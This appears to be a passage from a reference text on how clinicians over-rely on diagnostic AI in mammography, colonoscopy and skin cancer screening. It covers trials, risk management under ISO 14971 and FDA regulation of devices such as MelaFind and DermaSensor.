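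Software can also become less accurate when the images change. *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (Dermatology Times, 2026) describes a comparison of 652 physicians with three AI systems by Anriot, Thomas and colleagues at Claude Bernard University Lyon 1. Despite the words "real-world" in the headline, the test used 1,117 standardised cases with images and patient histories. The best system, PanDerm, chose the correct diagnostic category out of nine in 72.2% of cases when it analysed only magnified images of the lesions. Its accuracy fell to 66.3% when it also received ordinary clinical photographs and patient information. The researchers attributed part of the decline to photographs that were more complex than those in PanDerm's training data. No physician used the system's output, so this decline too was in the software's own performance.

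Clinicians in an experiment know that researchers will check their answers and that no patient will be harmed by a mistake. Being watched may lead them to examine the software's output more carefully than they would at the end of a long clinic, in which case the study underestimates over-reliance. The lack of consequences could make referrals either more or less likely. A doctor who would refer a real patient for fear of a lawsuit may feel free to trust an all-clear in a test, while another may refer more readily because nobody has to find an appointment. These effects are hard to measure because the patients in a test usually differ from those in a clinic as well.

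### Mammography software after 1998

The FDA approved the first detection software for mammography in 1998, after promising results on test sets. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, raised its payments for the software in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) reports an example of a test with many cancers. Nineteen radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 interval cancers, which are found between screenings after radiologists judged a mammogram negative. With the software, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2% without it. They also recalled 23.9% of women without cancer, up from 16.9%.

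In practice, false alarms increased after the software was introduced, but cancer detection barely changed. Researchers followed 43 American facilities from 1998 to 2002, seven of which introduced the software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could be due to chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms rose from 4.15 to 4.20.

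The choice of cancers helps to explain the difference. Radiologists had already missed every cancer in the 2003 test at least once, so the software had plenty of room to help. At the seven facilities, radiologists were finding four out of five cancers without it. Cancers were also much rarer in practice, at about 5.5 per 1,000 mammograms across the 43 facilities. The software in the test averaged 2.8 marks per case. At that rate, a radiologist would see about 500 marks for every woman with cancer, and could easily dismiss a mark that correctly identified the cancer.

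There were only 156 cancers at the seven facilities after they introduced the software, too few to rule out a modest benefit. In a larger analysis that NEJM Clinician summarises, covering 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, specificity fell only slightly where centres adopted the software, from 91.9% to 91.4%, and sensitivity did not change. In a later study of 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, specificity was almost identical, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

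The disappointing results stayed the same when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with the software, so unfamiliarity does not explain them. The results also cannot be due entirely to weaker radiologists choosing to use the software, because among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without it, the odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with it. That estimate is imprecise, and these radiologists used the software for most of their work, so the mammograms they read without it may have been unusual.

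The studies recorded whether radiologists used the software but did not compare its marks with their decisions, so they cannot show how often radiologists dismissed a correct mark or how often the software failed to mark a cancer. Software that only adds marks cannot hide a cancer that a radiologist would otherwise have seen. If sensitivity really fell among the 107 radiologists, they must have searched or judged the images differently, as the readers in Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment appeared to do.

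### Two screening programmes where the benefit held

Newer mammography software has done much better in practice. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read most of them, and two read those with the highest risk. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that AI reduced their reading work by 44%.

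Finding more cancers at screening is less impressive if more are also found later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, with funding from the Swedish Cancer Society, the Swedish government and others. There were 1.55 interval cancers (those found between screenings) per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be chance, but the results rule out an increase of more than 18%. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

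This trial provides the best evidence that screening need not get worse overall when software fails to flag some cancers. If radiologists often overlooked those cancers as a result, and nothing made up for it, interval cancers should have increased. Some losses could still have been hidden by larger gains on other cancers. The trial also changed several things at once: how many radiologists read each mammogram, the order of their work and the information on their screens. Its results therefore apply to the whole procedure, and the effects of better software and better use of it cannot be separated.

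The German PRAIM study came closer to ordinary use because radiologists chose when to use the software. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the software's manufacturer. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women after statistical adjustment, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

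More than half of the reported gain in cancer detection depends on an adjustment for how radiologists chose which viewer to use. The software tagged some mammograms as clearly normal, and some radiologists read those in the AI viewer and opened the rest in their old one, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. Eisemann and colleagues tested the adjustment in several ways and got similar results, but a randomised trial such as MASAI does not need it.

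PRAIM also recorded how radiologists responded to the software's output. If the software classified a mammogram as highly suspicious after the radiologist had judged it normal, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers. About one alert in 11 therefore helped to find a cancer, compared with one in hundreds of marks in the calculation for the older software. Alerts appeared in fewer than 1% of mammograms read with AI. More accurate software and a better workflow, in which radiologists gave their own opinion before seeing an alert, probably both contributed to the higher yield.

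The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Some of the women whose mammograms triggered those alerts may have had cancer. Rejecting their alerts would count as under-reliance, but only later follow-up can show how many such cases there were. Over-reliance on the "normal" tag is equally hard to count. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They still found 20 cancers among the tagged mammograms, so they were still checking them, but the study doesn't show how many cancers they missed.

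Much of the increase in cancers detected in PRAIM was in early cancers confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have caused harm. Detection of these rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be due to chance. MASAI's interval cancer results are more reassuring because they don't depend on counting every early cancer as a success.

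### Colonoscopy in trials and in everyday clinics

Results for colonoscopy vary more, even among studies of the same product. The 685-patient trial described at the start of this reference found a large gain in adenoma detection, and Sánchez cites a second trial by Wang and colleagues with a similar result. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial of 795 patients, found that the software GI Genius significantly helped experts but not less experienced endoscopists. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, also a randomised trial, found no significant gain in either group.

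In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested GI Genius during routine work at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The software helped the inexperienced group (100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study) but not the experienced group, the reverse of the Danish result.

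| Study | Endoscopists | Detection without software | Detection with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 685-patient trial, cited by Sánchez | All | 40.4% | 54.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, cited by Sánchez | All | 20.3% | 29.1% |
| Danish trial | Experts | 47.3% | 59.9% |
| *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* | Experienced | 43% | 44% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% |
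| Pedersen and colleagues | Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% |

The Norwegian figures count colonoscopies with a polyp of at least 5 mm, whereas the others count those with an adenoma of any size. This difference could hide some of the benefit, because much of the gain in the 685-patient trial came from adenomas of 5 mm or less. These are the least likely to be dangerous, so the software may find more growths without finding many more dangerous ones.

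The choice of measure can't fully explain the gap, because *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* counted adenomas and still found almost no difference among experienced endoscopists. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of non-randomised studies in which the software had no effect on detection in everyday practice. They suggest that experienced endoscopists may be less willing to follow the software, and report that some found its sound signal disturbing. But nobody reviewed which polyps the software marked and the endoscopist ignored, so the detection rates can't show whether the software or its users were at fault.

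The inexperienced endoscopists' detection rate rose temporarily, and most of that gain probably came from the software rather than from the practice they got during the study. After the software was removed, their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as at the start.

### Trust and software both change

A study done before approval usually records clinicians' first few hours or weeks with a product, before their trust in it has had much time to change. Eisemann and colleagues collected the PRAIM data while radiologists were still learning to use the software, and they warn that behaviour may change with familiarity. The radiologists accepted about half the alerts, but that figure may not predict how they would respond five years later.

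The manufacturer may also update the software. During PRAIM, Vara released ten updates and changed the underlying AI models three times. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares an older and a newer version of one mammography program on the same women's images. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the two versions were almost equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

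MASAI used the older version and assigned two radiologists to mammograms with the highest score. A screening programme that switched to the newer version would change which women get a second radiologist, even if radiologists behaved as before. Radiologists would also have to relearn how far to trust the software. Average accuracy for the year of the update would mix the two effects.

### Losing the ability to work without the software

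If clinicians lose skill by relying on software, their accuracy with it can also fall. Under the formula for a second read, if a clinician switches to the software's answer in half of all disagreements, a six-point drop in her unaided accuracy lowers her aided accuracy by three points. She loses the full six points whenever the software is unavailable.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists detected fewer adenomas in colonoscopies without AI after they began using it routinely. According to Sánchez, the share of these colonoscopies in which they detected adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. AI was not used in either set, so its accuracy cannot explain the difference. A loss of skill could, but so could a change in the patients, the workload or the reasons for doing a colonoscopy without AI. A before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate these explanations, and *Artificial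 Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 commentary, advises caution about the finding.

A plausible mechanism is that endoscopists who get used to waiting for the software to draw a box search less widely when no box is coming. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they had the software.

The Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in detection. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they used the software and in 27.2% after the researchers removed it. Three of the six endoscopists did worse and three did better. The confidence interval extends down to a 24% reduction in the odds of detection, which would mean a drop to about 23%. The trial therefore only narrowly rules out a loss as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues reported, and it used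 a different measure.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies also tested different situations. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while endoscopists were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using it. Both results could be right if people search less carefully while they are used to having help and recover once they stop using it. If so, a hospital that uses the software on most days would still have a problem, because its doctors would search less carefully whenever the system failed.

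Okumura and colleagues, whose study Pedersen and colleagues also discuss, found no decline in unaided detection over three years of use. But endoscopists normally improve over that much time, and the improvement could have hidden a loss of skill.

Trainees who rely on the software risk never learning to search without it. The limited evidence so far is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later got better results working independently than those who had trained conventionally. But the study compared only six people, and differences in talent or teaching could easily produce such a result.

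## How does use error enter the risk assessment of a device?

Before a company sells a diagnostic device, it has to work out how the device could harm patients, including through the decisions that doctors make with it. Most manufacturers follow ISO 14971, a standard that regulators in many countries recognise. The current edition is *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019). The manufacturer describes the intended use and the likely misuse, identifies what could go wrong, estimates each risk and reduces the risks that exceed the limits it has set. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer collects information to check those estimates.

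ISO requires each manufacturer to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels. Two companies with the same scanner and the same data could therefore disagree about whether over-reliance needs further control.

### From hazard to harm

Under ISO 14971, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to it. A sequence of events leads from the hazard to the hazardous situation. For example, mains voltage inside a machine is a hazard. If the casing cracks and a nurse touches the wire, she is in a hazardous situation, and the harm is a burn.

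The hazard is harder to identify in a diagnostic device, because information doesn't injure anyone directly. The standard's examples of hazards include incorrect information, but the Johner Institute, a consultancy, treats it as one step in a chain of causes that can lead to a hazard. When a scanner misses a melanoma, a manufacturer could call either the false "Monitor" result or the untreated tumour the hazard. Either choice works if the analysis includes the doctor's decision between the false result and the delayed diagnosis, because that is the step at which over-reliance happens.

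Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Manufacturers often split the probability into two parts:

probability of harm = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. The manufacturer usually plots the risk on a grid of probability against severity, which ranges from minor injury to death.

FDA's nonbinding guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) advises companies to give severity more weight than probability when they assess use errors, because probability is very difficult to determine and many errors are found only by watching people use the device. A delayed melanoma diagnosis can be fatal, so by this reasoning over-reliance needs attention even if nobody knows how common it is. But reader studies such as DermaSensor's can give a rough estimate of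 how often it happens.

### Use error, correct use and abnormal use

A companion standard, IEC 62366-1, covers usability. Normal use means following the instructions or accepted practice, and it can include use errors. Correct use is normal use without a use error. Abnormal use is a deliberate violation of normal use that the manufacturer could not reasonably prevent through the design of the user interface. The user interface includes the screen, controls, labels and training.

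The FDA defines use error more narrowly than IEC 62366-1. Under the FDA's definition, the user's action or inaction must differ from what the manufacturer expected. The outcome must differ from what the user expected and be at least potentially harmful, and device failure must not be the only cause. Neither definition requires the user to have been careless.

A doctor who holds DermaSensor's tip half off the mole makes a use error. Weighing the result sensibly with the patient's history is correct use, even if the patient turns out to have cancer. A doctor who knows what the label says but has a receptionist scan patients' backs, and sends home everyone with a "Monitor" result, seems to be engaging in abnormal use, unless a reasonable change to the device, such as a login for trained physicians, would have prevented it.

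ISO 14971 also has a broader category, reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. It covers professionals as well as lay users, and both intentional and unintentional misuse. A manufacturer therefore can't leave a type of misuse out of its analysis just because the label forbids it. After so many experiments on over-reliance, a company would struggle to argue that it could not have predicted some doctors following a wrong result.

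### One missed melanoma, link by link

Suppose physicians scan 100,000 suspicious lesions. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each applies only to the cases left by the row above.

| Link in the chain | Probability | Cases left | Controls that act on this link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lesion is a melanoma | 2% | 2,000 | Limits on which lesions doctors may scan |
| The device shows "Monitor" | 10% | 200 | More accurate software or a lower threshold |
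| The physician would have referred the patient without the device | 80% | 160 | A rule against scanning obvious melanomas |
| She sees the result and does not refer | 25% | 40 | Order of work, display, warnings and training |
| The delayed diagnosis harms the patient | 50% | 20 | A fixed follow-up visit |

The probability of harm is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000 scans. If the hazardous situation is a patient with melanoma losing a referral, P1 is the product of the first four probabilities (0.0004) and P2 is the last (0.50). The 0.02 share of melanomas is close to the share in DERM-SUCCESS (29 of 1,579 lesions). The 0.25 is the upper estimate from the pigmented-lesion study, and the 0.50 is a guess.

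Another 40 patients with melanoma get a false "Monitor" result, but the physician would not have referred them anyway, so their delayed diagnosis is not due to over-reliance.

The third link is unusual because the risk grows with the physician's skill, since a better doctor has more correct decisions to abandon. A manufacturer can try to limit this risk by telling physicians not to use the device when they are already confident of cancer. In its 2022 summary for the advisory panel, the FDA gave such an instruction as one reason why MelaFind's risk of false negatives was acceptable.

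Halving any one probability halves the total, but only if the others stay the same. If better software missed 5% of melanomas instead of 10%, 20 patients would lose a referral instead of 40. But if physicians trusted the better software more and dropped half of their referrals instead of a quarter, 40 patients would still lose one. The risk would be lower if physicians tended to miss the same melanomas as the software. If they would have referred only 60% of the patients whose melanomas the software misses, 30 would lose a referral instead of 40.

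The manufacturer can also weigh the remaining risk against the device's benefits. Without the device, the physicians would have missed 400 of the 2,000 melanomas. If the device flags 90% of those and the physicians change their minds in half of the flagged cases, they refer 180 more patients with melanoma, which outweighs the 40 lost referrals. The manufacturer should still record the 40, because it may be able to prevent some of them without losing the benefit.

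### Design first, warnings last

ISO 14971 lists three ways to control a risk, from most to least preferred and effective. The first is to make the design itself safe, the second is to add protective measures such as guards, interlocks and alerts, and the third is to provide information, including warnings and training. The FDA explains that information is less reliable because users have to remember it or look it up, and they forget their training and may not have the label at hand.

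A safe design for the fourth link might require the physician to record her decision before the scan. If she had decided to refer the patient, the device would never show "Monitor", so a false all-clear could not change her mind. But a correct all-clear could not prevent a needless referral either. Suppose the other 98,000 lesions are benign, the device gives an all-clear to 20% of them, and physicians would have referred half of those patients. If the all-clear leads physicians to drop a quarter of these 9,800 referrals, the device prevents 2,450 unnecessary appointments. The safer design would let all of these appointments go ahead in order to protect 40 patients with melanoma, which is about 61 unnecessary appointments for each patient protected.

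As a protective measure, the device could show its result but ask the physician for a reason before reversing a recorded decision to refer. Correct all-clears would still be useful, but a busy physician might type anything to dismiss the prompt. Information for users could include the number of melanomas the device misses and training with examples of false all-clears. Training alone is a doubtful safeguard, since physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of training and still made many errors when given flawed advice.

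The FDA gives automating tasks that people often get wrong by hand as an example of safe design. In diagnosis, automation can reduce one kind of error but also makes over-reliance possible. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider over-reliance because it is a new risk created by a control measure.

The manufacturer then has to test whether its controls work. The FDA calls a task critical if getting it wrong could cause serious harm, including compromised medical care. Deciding what to do after a "Monitor" result seems to qualify. If participants make errors on critical tasks, the company needs data to show that any better instructions or extra training it proposes would work. According to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, later FDA guidance also directs companies to their use-related risk analysis when they plan human factors submissions.

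The FDA recommends testing a device with at least 15 participants from each group of users, and advises companies to consider rare situations in which a use error could cause serious harm, such as a false all-clear for a melanoma. Suppose each of 15 physicians has decided to refer a patient and then sees a false all-clear. If each has a 25% chance of dropping the referral, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or about 99%. Even a test this small would almost certainly reveal the problem, unlike DermaSensor's test, which used mock lesions.

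### Use error, bad design or poor accuracy?

If a quarter of competent, trained physicians follow a device's false all-clear, it isn't obvious whether the fault lies with the physicians, the design or the device's accuracy. The FDA treated such errors as a use problem in its Federal Register order on skin devices, which placed risks from the accuracy of the device-aided user under "false results due to use error or improper device use".

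There is a good case for treating a physician's acceptance of a false result as a use error. The label tells physicians not to depend on the output alone, and the false result harms the patient only if the physician accepts it. Treating this as a use error also obliges the manufacturer to study how people use the device, which it might not do if it considered only the algorithm.

But a physician who over-relies on an all-clear may do the same thing as one who uses it well. In the example above, physicians drop 2,490 referrals after seeing "Monitor", and in 2,450 of these cases the lesion is benign. An instruction not to over-rely doesn't help them identify the 40 melanomas. They could keep every referral, which would be reasonable if they considered a 1.6% chance of melanoma too high, but then the all-clear would be of no use to them.

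The FDA's definition of use error is also hard to apply to over-reliance, because it requires behaviour that the manufacturer did not expect, and a company that has measured over-reliance in a reader study does expect it. One could reply that the error is giving the output too much weight, whatever the outcome, and that the company expects physicians to weigh it properly. But an observer can rarely tell from a single decision whether a physician gave the output too much weight. The error appears as a pattern across many cases, so a test that looks for individual mistakes may miss it.

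Human factors specialists would probably look first at the design. When many competent people make the same mistake, the device or the task is more likely to be the cause than carelessness. The FDA counts inappropriate use as a use-related hazard if the manufacturer anticipated it and could have reduced it but did not. On this view, the company would have to try a different display or order of work before relying on a warning. For example, "Monitor" sounds like an instruction, and physicians might treat the software's output more cautiously if the screen showed the remaining chance of cancer instead.

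The design of the software does not always cause over-reliance. A doctor may follow the output because the waiting room is full or because she doubts her own judgement, and a new screen might not change either of these. Researchers could test whether the display contributes by giving physicians the same outputs on two different displays. A difference in over-reliance would show that the display matters, but if there were no difference, other parts of the design could still contribute.

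A company might instead treat the physician and the device as one system and count over-reliance as part of its inaccuracy. Patients might well prefer this, since they care more about whether the melanoma is found than about whose mistake delayed it. Reader studies already measure this combined accuracy. But in the example, the 180 gains and 40 losses would be reported as a net gain of 140, which gives the company no reason to ask whether it could have prevented the losses. Combined accuracy also depends on who uses the device. In the Federal Register order, the FDA acknowledged that the accuracy of device-aided users may change over time or differ from the accuracy found in pre-approval studies.

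The strongest approach combines these views. The manufacturer can treat over-reliance as foreseeable and look first for causes in the design, because blaming only the user makes it too easy to add a warning and do nothing more. It can also report lost referrals separately from overall accuracy, because a larger overall benefit can hide a preventable harm.

### Overtrust in guidance on machine learning

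Guidance on machine learning uses the word "overtrust" for this problem. According to TechNation, an early report from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) included overtrust among five safety topics, along with others such as bias and data management. AAMI and the British Standards Institution (BSI) then developed a joint guide, AAMI TIR34971 or BS/AAMI 34971, which BSI published as *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023).

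*Machine Learning, AI and Risk Management* (2023), an article by Greenlight Guru, which sells risk management software, summarises the guide. Users may overtrust an application because they have too much confidence in it, underestimate the risk, have a heavy workload or lack confidence in themselves. A manufacturer could build these conditions into a test by including difficult lesions and a full patient list.

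In June 2026, ISO published its own guidance, ISO/TS 24971-2. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) reports that the guidance includes overtrust in a 15-row table that traces hazards to harms and possible controls. ISO's final draft (2026) also recommends that the risk team include usability specialists who understand how users might misinterpret the output.

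Neither document adds requirements to ISO 14971. NSF praises the new table but criticises the guidance for rarely explaining how to measure the risks it lists. A manufacturer could therefore record overtrust as a hazard and training as its control without finding out how many physicians follow a wrong result.

According to ISO's summary (2026), the new guidance also excludes devices that use large language models or other generative AI, so it doesn't cover systems like those in the ChatGPT trials. NSF points out that the boundary is unclear, for example when a company uses a language model only to sort cases into fixed categories.

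### What incident reports contain

After a device goes on sale, its risk estimates should improve as evidence comes in. In the United States, the FDA's public MAUDE database holds reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Manufacturers must report events in which their device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, and malfunctions that could do so if they happened again.

Researchers classified 266 MAUDE reports from 2015 to October 2021 that involved 25 machine-learning devices. They attributed 248 to the device and only 18 (7%) to its use. But 10 of the 18 use problems harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems, so the use problems were about four times as likely to have caused harm. That ratio may overstate the danger of use errors, because companies have to report many malfunctions that hurt nobody, while people may notice a use error only after someone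 has been hurt. One mammography system also accounted for 184 of the reports, mostly because of mechanical faults.

None of the 18 use problems involved a clinician following a wrong diagnosis. Eleven were mistakes in operating the device, such as wrong settings or a badly positioned patient. In the five cases closest to over-reliance, people having heart attacks checked themselves with a consumer heart monitor and saw "normal sinus rhythm". At least one delayed seeking help. The monitor detects irregular rhythms, not heart attacks, and the manufacturer pointed to the label and blamed use error. This could also be seen as a design problem, because a person with chest pain shouldn't be expected to know the difference.

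Newer analyses have much the same gap. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices and reports 489 adverse events involving only 36 of them: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The published information listed user errors as a potential risk for just 30 devices (4.3%).

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Cohen et al., 2025) examined reports on about 950 devices and concluded that the existing system cannot properly assess safety and effectiveness. It also warned that the number of reports is not necessarily a good measure of risk. One blood glucose monitor had 275 reports, 231 of them labelled as malfunctions, but many of those came from user error. In one case, the user had inserted expired test strips. Since such a visible error can be misclassified, the database is unlikely to show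 when a doctor gave a result too much weight.

### No reports for two skin devices

When the FDA searched its databases in 2022 for MelaFind and Nevisense, it found no valid adverse event reports. MAUDE had one entry under Nevisense's product code, but the event happened in May 2014, before the FDA had approved any device of that type. There was also one recall, of about 65 MelaFind units in 2015, because the manufacturer had changed the user interface software without submitting the change to the FDA.

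The absence of reports is some evidence against frequent, obvious injuries, such as burns or electric shocks, but very weak evidence about over-reliance. If the 20 patients in the worked example had been harmed and each case had a 1% chance of being reported, the probability that the FDA received no reports would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

A reporting rate that low is plausible because the physician may never learn of her mistake. A patient sent home with an undetected melanoma might get the diagnosis a year later from another doctor, who may not know about the scan. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a review protocol, gives three general reasons people fail to report device events. Some don't connect the event with the device, some don't know how to report it, and some work in places where reporting is uncommon.

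Even a physician who connects a missed cancer to the device might see nothing to report. A device with 95% sensitivity is expected to miss one cancer in 20, so a false all-clear does not necessarily mean that it malfunctioned. Hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but physicians' offices, where doctors check many moles, do not have to.

A report of a missed melanoma would also have to include the physician's opinion before the scan. Without it, nobody can tell whether she abandoned a correct referral or would have sent the patient home anyway. A scanner could store her first decision, the scan result and her final decision, and researchers could later compare these with biopsy and cancer registry records to estimate how often physicians drop correct referrals. The researchers would not have to wait for anyone to recognise and report a mistake.

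## What has the FDA required of skin cancer devices?

The FDA has tried to limit over-reliance on skin cancer devices mainly by deciding who may use them. In 2011 it approved the first one, MelaFind, for trained dermatologists only, and in 2024 it authorised DermaSensor for physicians who are not dermatologists. Since April 2026 it has required evidence that doctors are more accurate with devices like MelaFind than without them. It still does not require manufacturers to count how often doctors follow a wrong result.

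### MelaFind and the fear of untrained users

MelaFind takes images of a mole in visible and infrared light, and its software scores how disorganised the mole's structure is. The manufacturer applied for approval in 2009, and the FDA consulted a panel of outside advisers in November 2010. According to the Federal Register proposal of June 2022, the panel worried that untrained operators and doctors other than dermatologists would use the device, and that a negative result might lead a doctor to skip a needed biopsy or referral. The panel voted eight to seven, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks.

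The conditions of the 2011 approval address these worries. The FDA required the labelling to restrict the device to dermatologists who had successfully completed a training programme. They could scan pigmented lesions between 2 and 22 mm across when they wanted more information before deciding on a biopsy, but they could not use the result to confirm melanoma. In 2017 the FDA approved Nevisense, which measures how skin conducts a small electric current, also for dermatologists who wanted more information before deciding on a biopsy. They could not use it on obvious melanomas and had to treat its score as one part of their assessment.

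FDA team leader Colin Chen explained at a July 2022 meeting that some of MelaFind's approved wording was meant to reduce over-reliance (FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices Panel*, 2022). But the agency had little evidence of how dermatologists would respond to the device, because the reader study before approval had compared MelaFind's output with the decisions of dermatologists who could not see that output. The FDA therefore required another study after approval.

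In that study, dermatologists looked at a lesion, decided whether to biopsy it, saw "MelaFind Positive" or "MelaFind Negative", and decided again. When the result was positive, they switched from no biopsy to biopsy in 31% of cases. Only 7% of the added biopsies were of melanomas or other high-grade lesions, so there were about 13 needless biopsies for each useful one. The dermatologists' sensitivity rose by about 2%.

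The same design could have shown how often dermatologists cancelled a biopsy after a false negative result, as the 2010 panel had feared they would. Henry Lee, the FDA medical officer who presented the findings in 2022, gave no figure for this. The rise in sensitivity shows only that the dermatologists gained more correct decisions than they lost. The study ended in 2016, after the FDA received additional data supporting the device. Binita Ashar, who directed the responsible FDA office, conceded at the meeting that the study may not have met expectations.

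Lee also presented published research on MelaFind. In an online experiment by Hauschild and colleagues with 211 German dermatologists, those who saw the device's results had higher sensitivity than those who did not (78% compared with 69.5%) but lower specificity (45.8% compared with 55.9%). In a review of seven studies by Winkelmann and colleagues, both measures improved, with specificity rising from 52% to 58%. These results conflict on whether the device leads to more needless biopsies, and Lee's summary did not separate the correct decisions lost from those gained.

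### The 2022 proposal and its critics

In June 2022 the FDA proposed moving devices like MelaFind and Nevisense from class III to class II. It relied on MelaFind's application, the 2010 panel, published studies and its own databases of incidents and recalls. It could not use Nevisense's application, because the law lets the agency use such data for reclassification only six years after approval. Much of the case therefore depended on MelaFind, which was no longer on sale. Maral Skelsey, a dermatologist on the 2022 panel who had used both devices, had stopped using MelaFind because of its false positives.

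In the proposal, the FDA warned of users who do not follow the "appropriate reading protocol" but did not mention over-reliance. A month later, when it asked the panel about the planned controls, it listed a caution against over-reliance in its summary of the labelling.

The panel did not take a formal vote, but most members opposed the change. According to the FDA transcript, only two of the 16 who gave an opinion thought the FDA had enough information to write special controls. They were Katalin Roth, a specialist in geriatric medicine, and Veronica Rotemberg, a dermatologist who studies AI and who wanted many more controls than the FDA had proposed.

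Some members thought expertise would protect against over-reliance. Karla Ballman, a biostatistician, argued that dermatologists who strongly disagreed with a device would trust their own judgement. Murad Alam, a dermatologist, doubted that the few people using Nevisense always followed its results. They may be right when the dermatologist is confident, but these devices are for lesions the dermatologist is unsure about. MelaFind's positive results had changed many decisions about such lesions. Ballman and Alam still opposed class II for other reasons.

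Rotemberg argued that the accuracy of a device's output cannot predict how well a dermatologist will perform with it. Dermatologists respond differently to a probability than to a yes-or-no result, she said, and may use a device more or less as their confidence in it changes. She also asked what happens to patients after a false negative. Some would have a biopsy anyway for another reason, and a patient whose doctor checks the mole again in three months is safer than one who never returns. She called for studies in the clinic because dermatologists perform significantly worse in reader studies than with real patients.

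Other members objected that nobody had agreed how to weigh a missed melanoma against a needless biopsy. Ballman pointed out that a device could reach perfect sensitivity by recommending a biopsy for everyone. Steven Skates, a biostatistician who studies early cancer detection, suggested a measure that amounts to

benefit-risk ratio = cancers found ÷ (cancers missed + needless biopsies ÷ 700)

The 700 means that 700 needless biopsies count as much as one missed cancer, though Skates was willing to let dermatologists change this value. In MelaFind's main study, the dermatologists found 173 melanomas and other high-grade lesions, missed 2 and wrongly suspected 1,375 benign lesions. MelaFind missed 3 and wrongly flagged 1,300. Skates calculated a ratio of 43 for the dermatologists and 35 for MelaFind, and he wanted new devices to match the dermatologists' ratio.

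This measure has the advantage of making the FDA state how much worse one error is than the other, but a single missed cancer can change the ratio a lot. If MelaFind had missed two cancers instead of three, its ratio would have been about 45, higher than the dermatologists'. Another limitation is that Skates's figures compare dermatologists with the device, whereas the FDA needs to know how dermatologists perform when they use it. As Rotemberg pointed out, the dermatologists in that study never saw MelaFind's results.

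Roth was less worried, because doctors usually have time to correct a mistake about melanoma. She suggested that every patient examined with a device could have a follow-up six months later. This would catch some missed cancers whether the doctor had over-relied on the device or had simply agreed with it. The FDA did not include such a visit in the final rule.

### Objections from a manufacturer and a consumer group

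SciBase, the Swedish manufacturer of Nevisense, also opposed the proposal. Its chief executive, Simon Grant, told the panel that companies can influence a study's results through its design, for example by including mostly advanced melanomas. He feared that the FDA would have less say over study design in class II. He also warned that a manufacturer of a class II device can decide for itself that a change is too small to report, although small changes to AI software can have large effects.

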